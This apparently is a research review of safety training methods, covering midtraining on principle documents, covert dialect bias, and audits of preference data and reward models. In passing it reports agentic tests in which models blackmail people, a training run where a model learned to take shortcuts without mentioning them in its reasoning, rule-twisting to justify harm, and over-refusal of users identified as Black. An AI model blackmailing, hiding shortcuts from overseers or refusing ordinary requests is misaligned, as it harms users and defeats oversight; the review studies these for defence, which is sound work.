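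Varying the setting of ordinary safety training also helped. The team took chat exercises with harmful requests and added more elaborate system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task, leaving the user's request unchanged. Misaligned actions in the agent tests fell somewhat faster than with the plain exercises. Part of the original problem may have been that the mere presence of tools made a situation unfamiliar.

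### Teaching the principles before the behaviour

The stories about well-behaved AIs are an example of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model learns from documents instead of chats. Midtraining is meant to change the model's default behavior in situations that later training doesn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution and positive stories reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the gains from constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

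Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on such documents first can determine how it generalizes from ambiguous examples. They trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same tastes as a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same chats expressing those tastes. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

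The method also reduced agentic misalignment when the documents explained why a model should not put its own survival above everything else. Midtraining on these documents and then fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively. But with enough of these conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining.

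Li and colleagues used the same method to compare explicit rules with explained values. They tested three documents containing the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one with added reasons, and one with added subrules. Reasons and subrules both reduced misaligned actions, but reasons did more to stop models from twisting their rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. The results support Anthropic's expectation that a model generalises better when it understands a rule's purpose, but the improvement from subrules also supports OpenAI's case for detail.

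Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports similar success on a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. According to the paper, midtraining followed by chat fine-tuning gave the model chosen traits, and the chat stage instilled them robustly enough to appear outside the training situations.

Other results are less encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described midtraining a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two differed on questions resembling the documents, but after reasoning training they behaved about equally well in realistic agent tasks, and no better than a copy with no midtraining. Unlike in the more successful experiments, OpenAI deliberately left out safety training afterwards. In the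 Qwen experiments, too, midtraining alone fell far short of the combined result.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the method also depends heavily on the later fine-tuning examples. Their models assigned ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. A model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time when both approaches gave the same answer in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples. When the team changed 164 of those examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. Those 164 were the only examples that showed which approach to follow. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter as much as before.

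Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Both models fully learned the rules demonstrated in fine-tuning, with or without midtraining. The gains for the other rules shrank when the team replaced worked examples in the documents with descriptions. This suggests that naming a harm in a constitution may help somewhat, but examples of how to handle it help much more.

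### Do the results for agents apply to ordinary harms?

The agent experiments measure a few dramatic acts, such as blackmail, that differ in important ways from ordinary harm categories. Nearly everyone condemns blackmail, and Claude's own reasoning in the test sometimes used the word before going ahead. The model already had the relevant knowledge, so training only had to get the model to use it. But how much medical or legal advice a model should give is partly a company's decision, which a model can't work out from general ethics. Ethical reasoning may therefore help less with advice, political campaigning and copyright than with fraud or violence.

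Too much caution also does more harm in ordinary categories than with blackmail. An agent can refuse to blackmail anyone without becoming less useful, but a model that is equally cautious about every question on drugs will fail patients and pharmacists. Tests of transfer between ordinary categories therefore need harmless prompts from the held-out category as well as harmful ones.

Some evidence suggests that good behavior learned in conversations about health can carry over to other subjects, and the reverse. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and care about risks. These conversations made up 5% of the data in the final stage of training. When all of them concerned health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated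 to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible coding tasks. When none concerned health or science, the model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including one for disallowed mental health answers.

The reward used in training mattered more than the subjects covered. Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the training on the full mix of subjects but rewarded only general helpfulness and instruction-following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the original rewards improved significantly on seven. Adding prompts about a neglected harm may therefore achieve little if raters or reward models score the answers only for helpfulness.

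None of these experiments removed one harm category at a time from a large set of preference pairs and measured how the model then responded to harmful and harmless requests in that category. Without that test, we can't tell how much of a rare harm's suppression comes from its own pairs and how much from pairs about other harms. The same uncertainty applies to staged training, which reduced harmful answers in rare categories without adding any pairs. Transfer is also limited because a general tendency to avoid harm works only when the model detects the harm, which it sometimes fails to do when the cues are indirect.

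## Why do covert forms of a harm survive when the overt forms are gone?

Racial bias is the best case for studying how a model can avoid a harm in one form and commit it in another, because researchers have measured both forms in the same models. Bias is overt when the prompt names the group, and covert when an indirect cue such as dialect triggers it. If covert racism survives, a shortage of data about racism can't be the whole reason, because discrimination was among the most common targets of Anthropic's red team, and hate, harassment and violence made up the largest share of the training prompts in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues.

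### The same message in two dialects

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar, associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested how language models judge people who use it. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' characters. Their version, matched-guise probing, puts a model in the listener's place:

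1. Take a tweet in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and a version with the same meaning in standard American English. The team had 2,019 such pairs.
2. Put each version into a prompt such as: A person who says "..." tends to be. The prompt never mentions race.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
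4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions, and average over all the pairs and several wordings of the prompt.

For a word $x$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{African American English text } i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard English text } i)}$$

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the African American English version of a text and 0.2% after the other version, the log ratio for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the word more strongly with speakers of African American English. Both versions have the same meaning, so only the dialect can explain the difference.

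The results were similar for unpaired tweets in each dialect, a less controlled but more realistic test, since dialect and topic often go together.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from studies, beginning in 1933, that had asked Americans about racial stereotypes. When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in the dialect, the top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, these covert associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans those studies had recorded.

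The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least strongly with psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose to convict for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. The experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's verdict, although a real court would not decide a case on one tweet.

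Hofmann and colleagues found that individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future or leaving out "is", were each enough to evoke the stereotypes. They also tested whether the models were reacting against any unusual spelling or grammar, or against dialects in general, and found that neither accounted for the results.

### What human feedback changed

To measure the effect of preference training, the team compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The favourability scores run from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

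| Model and cue | Top five adjectives | Average favourability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | −0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, race named | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | 1.05 |
| GPT-3, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, dialect only | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | −1.03 |

After training with human feedback, overt stereotypes became much more favourable while covert ones barely changed, so the gap between them grew. Neither the small change in how favourable the covert stereotypes were nor the slight increase in their strength was statistically significant. According to the paper's discussion, models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that feedback left covert prejudice roughly unchanged.

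The comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between the two models. It may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Larger models understood African American English better and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice.

### A harm that no single answer reveals

Hofmann and colleagues argue that overt racism disappears because people know about it. Developers filter it out of the pretraining text, and raters mark it down. Fewer people recognise covert racism, so no stage of training targets it.

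The format of preference data makes this worse. A preference pair keeps the prompt fixed and varies the answer, whereas dialect prejudice appears only when someone varies the prompt and compares the answers. A rater can see that "African Americans are lazy" is prejudiced, but when a model suggests work as a cook, the rater can't know that it would have suggested economics to someone who wrote the same message in standard English. Even a careful rater with a good written policy may have no reason to mark the answer down.

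The reward is computed from one answer at a time, so the training objective has no term for treating two speakers alike. Thousands more preference pairs about racism might not reduce the covert form if they all show racism that a rater can recognise from one answer.

### When a model reads "black" as a colour

Missing data would explain why covert bias stays the same, but alignment can also increase it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. They wrote 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with statements, such as one linking "black" with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself.

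| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Score without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly removed the explicit bias but raised the implicit bias by 27 points. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white" in the prompts, the aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. When the prompts made clear that the words meant colours, it was 93.6%, almost the same as when the meaning was ambiguous. This suggests that the aligned model was reading "black" as a colour and so did not apply whatever it had learned about race.

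To check this inside a model, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They saved the model's activations for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt, then asked the model whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They replaced the activations for the hidden word with the saved ones and measured how the probability of each answer changed:

$$\text{race-blind score} = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

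A positive score means the saved activations represent colour more than race. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous prompts, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours and −0.345 with names. The base model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous prompts, so it represented both meanings about equally.

If failing to represent race causes the bias, restoring that representation should reduce it. The team tested this in two ways on the aligned 8B model, which had an implicit bias of 97.3%. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the bias to 71.2%, and worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that answered ambiguous questions about black and white in terms of race lowered it to about 42%. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked just as well, while fine-tuning only the late layers lowered it only to 58.7%.

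Fine-tuning the early layers to make the model more aware of race also reduced its overt bias. Explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ, a standard test of social bias, fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. The share of replies that failed to give a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Fine-tuning the late layers or all layers raised that share to about 17%.

The 61.1% complicates the explanation, however. The 8B model was still overtly biased after alignment, so it may have had few safeguards for a representation of race to trigger. Many of the fine-tuning examples also described racial disparities, so they may have taught the model to be careful about race in general, as well as that "black" can mean a race. Inserting activations is a cleaner test, and its smaller effect is probably a better guide to how much the missing representation matters.

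Sun and colleagues count any pairing that someone could plausibly read as racial, so some of the implicit bias they measured may also come from old associations of the colour black with death or evil. They did not test dialect, so their mechanism is only a possible explanation for the results of matched-guise probing. A model might link "finna" with laziness without representing the speaker's race strongly enough to trigger the caution it shows when a prompt names African Americans. Testing this would require the same patching experiment on pairs of texts in the two dialects.

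### Reward models mark the dialect down

Reward models could correct covert bias if they scored answers equally well in both dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs, before and after a rule-based program translated the prompts and answers into African American English. After translation, average accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant in 12 of the models.

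Some of the errors concerned safety. One reward model preferred a refusal to the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" After translation, when the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN. Preference training with that reward model could suppress a harm for one group of users and encourage it for another.

The reward models also scored answers in standard English higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. The difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations, depending on the model. This result matters more for training than a low score in isolation because it compares two answers to the same prompt. Training on such rewards would push a chat model towards replying in standard English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used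 the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The translation program may account for part of the penalty. Reviewers found that its pronunciation spellings preserved meaning well but rated them only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, nine reward models scored the African American English version significantly higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no clear preference. Most of those texts were tweets, and the team scored them without a prompt, so they are not typical of the data reward models are trained on. The results are good evidence that reward models score answers less accurately in the dialect, but weaker evidence that they penalize the dialect itself.

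A chat model's prejudice against people who don't write in standard English probably comes from pretraining, and the reward model contributes mainly by failing to correct it. A reward model can favor standard English in answers without teaching the chat model that prejudice.

### Judging tenants and neighbours in 2026

Covert bias has not disappeared from newer models, though its size depends on how researchers measure it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) applied matched-guise probing to housing. The study gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences, each in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and asked about the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

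Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. The two Nigerian varieties share a national identity but differ in prestige, so nationality alone does not explain the models' responses.

These averages are small. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue, and found that the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. Abdullah and Orji put more weight on which words changed most. For neighbours, "shady" became 74% more probable after African American English, and "foreign" became 135% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin.

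Even these word patterns are hard to interpret, because some opposite words both became more probable. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The two penalised varieties were also the hardest for the models to predict. But confusion can't explain every case of dialect bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared real dialect with standard German containing random errors. Models showed more bias against the dialect than against the German with errors on every trait except friendliness.

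The housing study found that covert associations remain in some models. It included both base and instruction-tuned models but did not compare them, so it does not show whether preference training reduced those associations.

### Saying who you are and sounding like it

If safety training mainly makes models respond to the names of groups, stating an identity should change a model's behaviour more than signalling it through dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested this by having two models complete 2,219 sentence openings based on Wikipedia. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others had no introduction and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English).

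The researchers report a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect reduces refusals to near zero. But one of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. For the other, Gemma-3-12B, only 38 of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals actually declined on grounds of policy. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Dividing the evasions by the number of prompts gives approximate rates:

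| Prompt | Evasions | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced as a Black man | 630 | 28% |
| Introduced as a white or Singaporean man (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
| No introduction, African American English | 116 | 5% |
| No introduction, standard English | 95 | 4% |
| No introduction, Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Without an introduction, prompts in African American English produced slightly more evasions than prompts in standard English. The large difference was between prompts with and without an introduction, so the figures don't show that this dialect gets around safeguards. The sentence openings were also mostly harmless, and only the instruction was in dialect.

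The study shows that naming a user's race can change how a model treats an ordinary task. The user introduced as Black received the most evasions, which resembles the over-refusal that identity terms caused in models trained on Anthropic's data. Overt cues can therefore make a model too cautious with the people its safeguards were meant to protect.

### Why naming a dialect can increase bias

Hofmann and colleagues found that naming the group made the models' associations more favourable. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that a label could have the opposite effect. They asked three models to rate two dialect versions of each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models saw the versions separately or side by side, with or without a label naming the dialect.

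All three models generally rated the standard version better, and comparing the versions side by side usually widened the gap. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect sizes grew by an average of 52%. Employers may ask a model to rank job candidates against each other, so a test that shows the model one candidate at a time could underestimate the bias.

Naming the dialect had a less consistent effect. It increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model in side-by-side ratings, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B in separate ratings. These results only partly support the claim in the paper's discussion that naming the dialect intensified bias across all models and traits.

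Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal:

- Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. Safety training has taught models to avoid insulting African Americans, but it may contain few examples about ways of speaking.
- The later study asked about the tweet and not the person. The largest gaps in separate ratings were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, and a model may treat a dialect label as information about how formal the writing is.
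- A label in a side-by-side comparison tells the model exactly how the two tweets differ, which may encourage it to give them different scores.

The German study supports the first explanation. Bui and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven regional dialects. They either showed the model a text in dialect or only told it that the writer used one, then asked it to make decisions, such as which of two writers should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. In 88% of the 52 cases with a significant difference, naming the dialect produced more bias than showing a text written in it. Bui and colleagues note that safety work often focuses on racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialect.

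Overt bias therefore isn't always easier to suppress than covert bias. Naming a group helps when safety training has linked that label to caution, as it has for major racial groups. "Bavarian dialect" is just as explicit as "African American", but few raters or red teams are likely to have thought of it. The first names in *Aligned but Blind* fit this account too, since the aligned model handled "DeShawn" better than "black", even though DeShawn is only an indirect sign of race.

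Kondapally and colleagues also tried a remedy that compares prompts instead of answers. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated the two versions separately, the gap narrowed for about half the traits and widened for others. The results were also mixed when it rated them side by side. Adding the missing comparison between prompts is evidently not enough on its own, at least with a single model and about 2,000 pairs of tweets.

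### A parallel in written reasoning

Something similar can happen when training penalises what a model writes about its own behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

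In both cases, training acted on the visible form of a problem, and anyone who checked only that form would have seen a large improvement. The comparison is less useful for explaining the cause. When a model writes that it is taking a shortcut, it describes the behaviour itself, so penalising the description can teach it to take the same shortcut silently. An overt stereotype, however, doesn't describe how a model will treat someone who writes in dialect. Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism, but their measurements show only that overt associations improved and covert ones did not.

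The increase in implicit bias that Sun and colleagues found looks more like Google's result, but they attribute it to the model failing to represent race, rather than to its output not showing what it represents. The remedies also differ. Google can leave written reasoning out of the reward to keep it useful as evidence, but a lab that stopped training against overt racism would probably bring it back without making its model fairer to people who write in dialect.

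## How can a lab audit its preference data and reward model?

A lab can find many of the gaps described so far before it trains the chat model, because it already has the preference pairs and the reward model. It can count the pairs that cover each harm and situation, work out which preferences the raters' choices reflect, and test which answers the reward model scores higher.

### The coverage table

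A coverage table has a row for each harm and a column for each situation. Each cell gives the number of pairs, the raters' agreement, and the share of pairs whose chosen answer is acceptable, not just better than the rejected one. That share matters because raters often choose between two bad answers, as the manual audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data showed. In experiments on general-purpose data, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers affected the trained model more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers.

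This table uses invented numbers for a set of 100,000 preference pairs. Agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and each pair counts in only one cell.

| Harm | Short chat | Long conversation | Tool use | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 42,000; 0.60; 90% | 1,500; 0.55; 85% | 0 | 6,000; 0.35; 60% |
| Fraud | 36,000; 0.80; 85% | 1,000; 0.75; 80% | 100; 0.70; 75% | 3,000; 0.60; 70% |
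| Self-harm | 10,000; 0.70; 45% | 200; 0.30; 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Emotional reliance | 200; 0.20; 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the 16 cells are empty and two contain 78% of the pairs, despite the large total. Only 200 of the 10,200 self-harm pairs are long conversations, and only 60 of those have an acceptable chosen answer. All the pairs on emotional reliance come from short chats, although that harm usually develops over many messages.

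An empty cell shows where the lab is relying on safety to carry over from other harms and situations. Safety does partly carry over, so the model won't necessarily behave badly there. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) separates coverage, which means including the relevant cases at all, from sufficiency, which means having enough of them to assess reliably. The data fails on coverage for hate in tool use, and probably on sufficiency for self-harm in long conversations.

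Real data sets can be large and still lack examples of some harms. The training data for *Jev-Guard* (2026), a system that checks the actions of AI agents, contain 377,930 audit records, but 172 of the category entries have no positive example. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 data sets in Hausa, Swahili and French. The largest has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, but none in Hausa or Swahili. The audit found no material on self-harm or sexual content that originated in Hausa or Swahili. One Swahili set of 101,014 items combined three sets already in the audit, so counting it as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data.

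### Choosing the rows and filling the cells

The rows should come from several taxonomies with different origins, such as a company's usage policy, government regulations and a list drawn up by clinicians. Merging them takes judgement. Onuoha and colleagues found at least ten incompatible labelling schemes, and matched labels by definition rather than by name. They entered a label under two categories if it spanned both, and kept the original wording so that others could check the decision. They left out labels that fitted none of their six categories, such as fraud. A lab should examine such labels most closely, because each may be a row missing from its own list.

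Checking a random sample by hand works badly for rare harms. In a random sample of 1,000 pairs from the invented set, a reviewer would expect to see two long conversations about self-harm, and would have a 14% chance of seeing none. A lab can do better by sorting all the pairs automatically and then checking a fixed number from every cell.

Automatic sorting can fail on particular harms. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model record a few facts about each prompt and answer, such as the topic, whether the user wanted a specific method, and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned these facts into a verdict on each answer, and the answer with the better verdict was preferred. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored facts and see which rule produced it. On 200 prompts that people had also labelled,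 the model gave unusable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. A lab that discarded such failures would undercount self-harm without noticing.

A label can also be wrong even when its derivation is recorded. If the model mistakes a harmless chemistry question for a request for a dangerous procedure, the rules will mark a refusal as justified every time. People still have to check the recorded facts.

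*CourtGuard* (2026) combined automated and human checking. A language model looked for content that broke a safety policy but was labeled safe in the benchmark, and the team changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the model. The paper reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, another safety data set. The auditors focused on cases where the model disagreed with the existing label, so errors shared by the model and the label would have remained.

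### What are the conversations about?

A table covers only the harms that someone has put in it. Other methods start from the data and try to recover the values expressed there. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) still began with a taxonomy, but of human values instead of harms. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields and grouped what they found into seven values: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice with human and animal rights.

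Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, after reaching an agreement of 0.85 on a shared trial set of 200. The team then trained a classifier on these labels, which reached about 80% accuracy, and applied it to three full data sets. People checked 500 of its outputs and judged 84% correct. The classifier did worst on empathy and well-being, the values a lab would most want to track for mental health conversations.

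| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Knowledge and information seeking dominate overall, while justice and rights account for only about eight of the 19,578 answered questions in WebGPT Comparisons.

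However, Value Imprint's results for the chosen and rejected conversations are almost identical, so they reveal little about what raters preferred. This is probably because the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each conversation, and the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation differ only in the final reply. For the other two datasets, Obi and colleagues classified only one answer per question, so there was nothing to compare. Value Imprint is therefore more useful for finding out what the conversations are about than which values training would reward.

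### Turning choices back into principles

Inverse constitutional AI does use the raters' choices. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces preferences, and Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process:

1. A language model sees a pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
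2. A program clusters similar principles.
3. It keeps one from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for one answer, the other, or "not relevant".
5. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the labels, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

Findeis and colleagues test the final list of principles by giving only that list to another model, which tries to reproduce the raters' choices on new pairs. On AlpacaEval's 648 ordinary human comparisons, the list barely helped because the model already agreed with the raters, so they reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with principles derived from only 65 pairs. The method can therefore recover preferences the model doesn't share. But when a lab's data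 agree with the model's own preferences, good predictions are weak evidence that the principles are right.

The default settings would also remove most principles about rare harms. In the invented data set, a principle about emotional reliance would apply to 0.2% of pairs and fail the 10% test however accurate it was. The ranking also favors principles that apply to many pairs. A principle that is right about all 200 of those pairs scores 200, while "prefer longer answers", if relevant to 97,000 pairs and right 57% of the time, scores 13,580. Since the method works with a few dozen pairs, a lab can avoid both problems by running it separately on each row of the coverage table.

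*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that a list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. When a language model judged freely using a list, it chose the same answer as a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. Different language models applying the same principle also agreed on 73% of votes, compared with 81% when one model repeated the task. The paper's improved method, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites vague ones using examples where they failed. It raised agreement between the free judge and the majority vote from 73% to 78%.

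Clifford and colleagues suggest auditing preference data before training by checking whether each pair's predicted label changes with the model or the voting rule. If it does, the principles don't settle that case, and a person should review the pair.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) takes half its principles from preference annotations and half from constitutions that stakeholders wrote. It can't score the stakeholders' principles against the raters' choices, because those principles did not come from comparisons of answers. They are still useful in an audit because stakeholders can name values that the preference pairs never tested.

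### Finding the features that predict a choice

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid asking a language model to guess at reasons. Their method first looks only at how the two answers in each pair differ:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
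2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to name the difference. Test the name on 300 other pairs, and keep the feature only if the name fits.
3. Estimate how each feature affects the raters' choices, after allowing for length.

The last step uses the regression

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\,z + c\,\ell)$$

where $z$ is the strength of the feature in answer A relative to B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $b$ shows how strongly raters favour the feature. The features from the first two steps are the preferences a data set can measure. If both answers to every prompt about suicide are refusals, the data can't show whether raters prefer a refusal to instructions, however many pairs there are. A lab can check this before it pays anyone for labels.

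Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven data sets. These are some of the features they found:

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
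| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

On LMArena, visitors vote between the answers of two models. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had properly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly voted against the refusal. A lab that mixes LMArena data with HH-RLHF is therefore training on contradictory preferences about refusal.

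When the team reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a small reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). The model's other scores did not clearly change.

Nobody would have thought to list sustainability among the values to check. Raters probably disliked that the answers brought it up where it was irrelevant, rather than sustainability itself, since most called themselves centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

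The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss a good deal of what drives choices. They did reveal the unsafe votes on LMArena, which inverse constitutional AI missed in the team's comparison. But with only 32 features per data set, a harm found in a few hundred of 100,000 pairs is unlikely to get its own feature.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a newer method that gives preferences names people can inspect and correct. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, participants' corrections improved predictions of their later choices. The named preferences captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers, the kind of data labs need to audit.

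### Measuring the reward model's score gaps

Even good pairs don't guarantee a good reward model, so a lab should test it directly. For each harm category $c$, it writes $n$ prompts with two answers that match in length, tone and format and differ only in the harm. One answer to a question about dieting might recommend regular meals, for example, and the other several days without food. The average score gap is

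$$G_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{safe}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{harmful}})\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for an answer to prompt $x_i$. Comparing gaps across categories shows where training will push hardest. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.4 for extreme dieting multiplies the odds of the safe answer by only 1.5, compared with 20 for the three-point gap in the earlier phishing example.

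The lab should also report how often the gap is negative. If nine prompts have a gap of 3 and one has a gap of −2, the average is 2.5, but training would make the model more harmful on the tenth prompt. The lab also needs to test harmless versions of the prompts, to catch a reward model that scores refusals highly whether or not the prompt is harmful.

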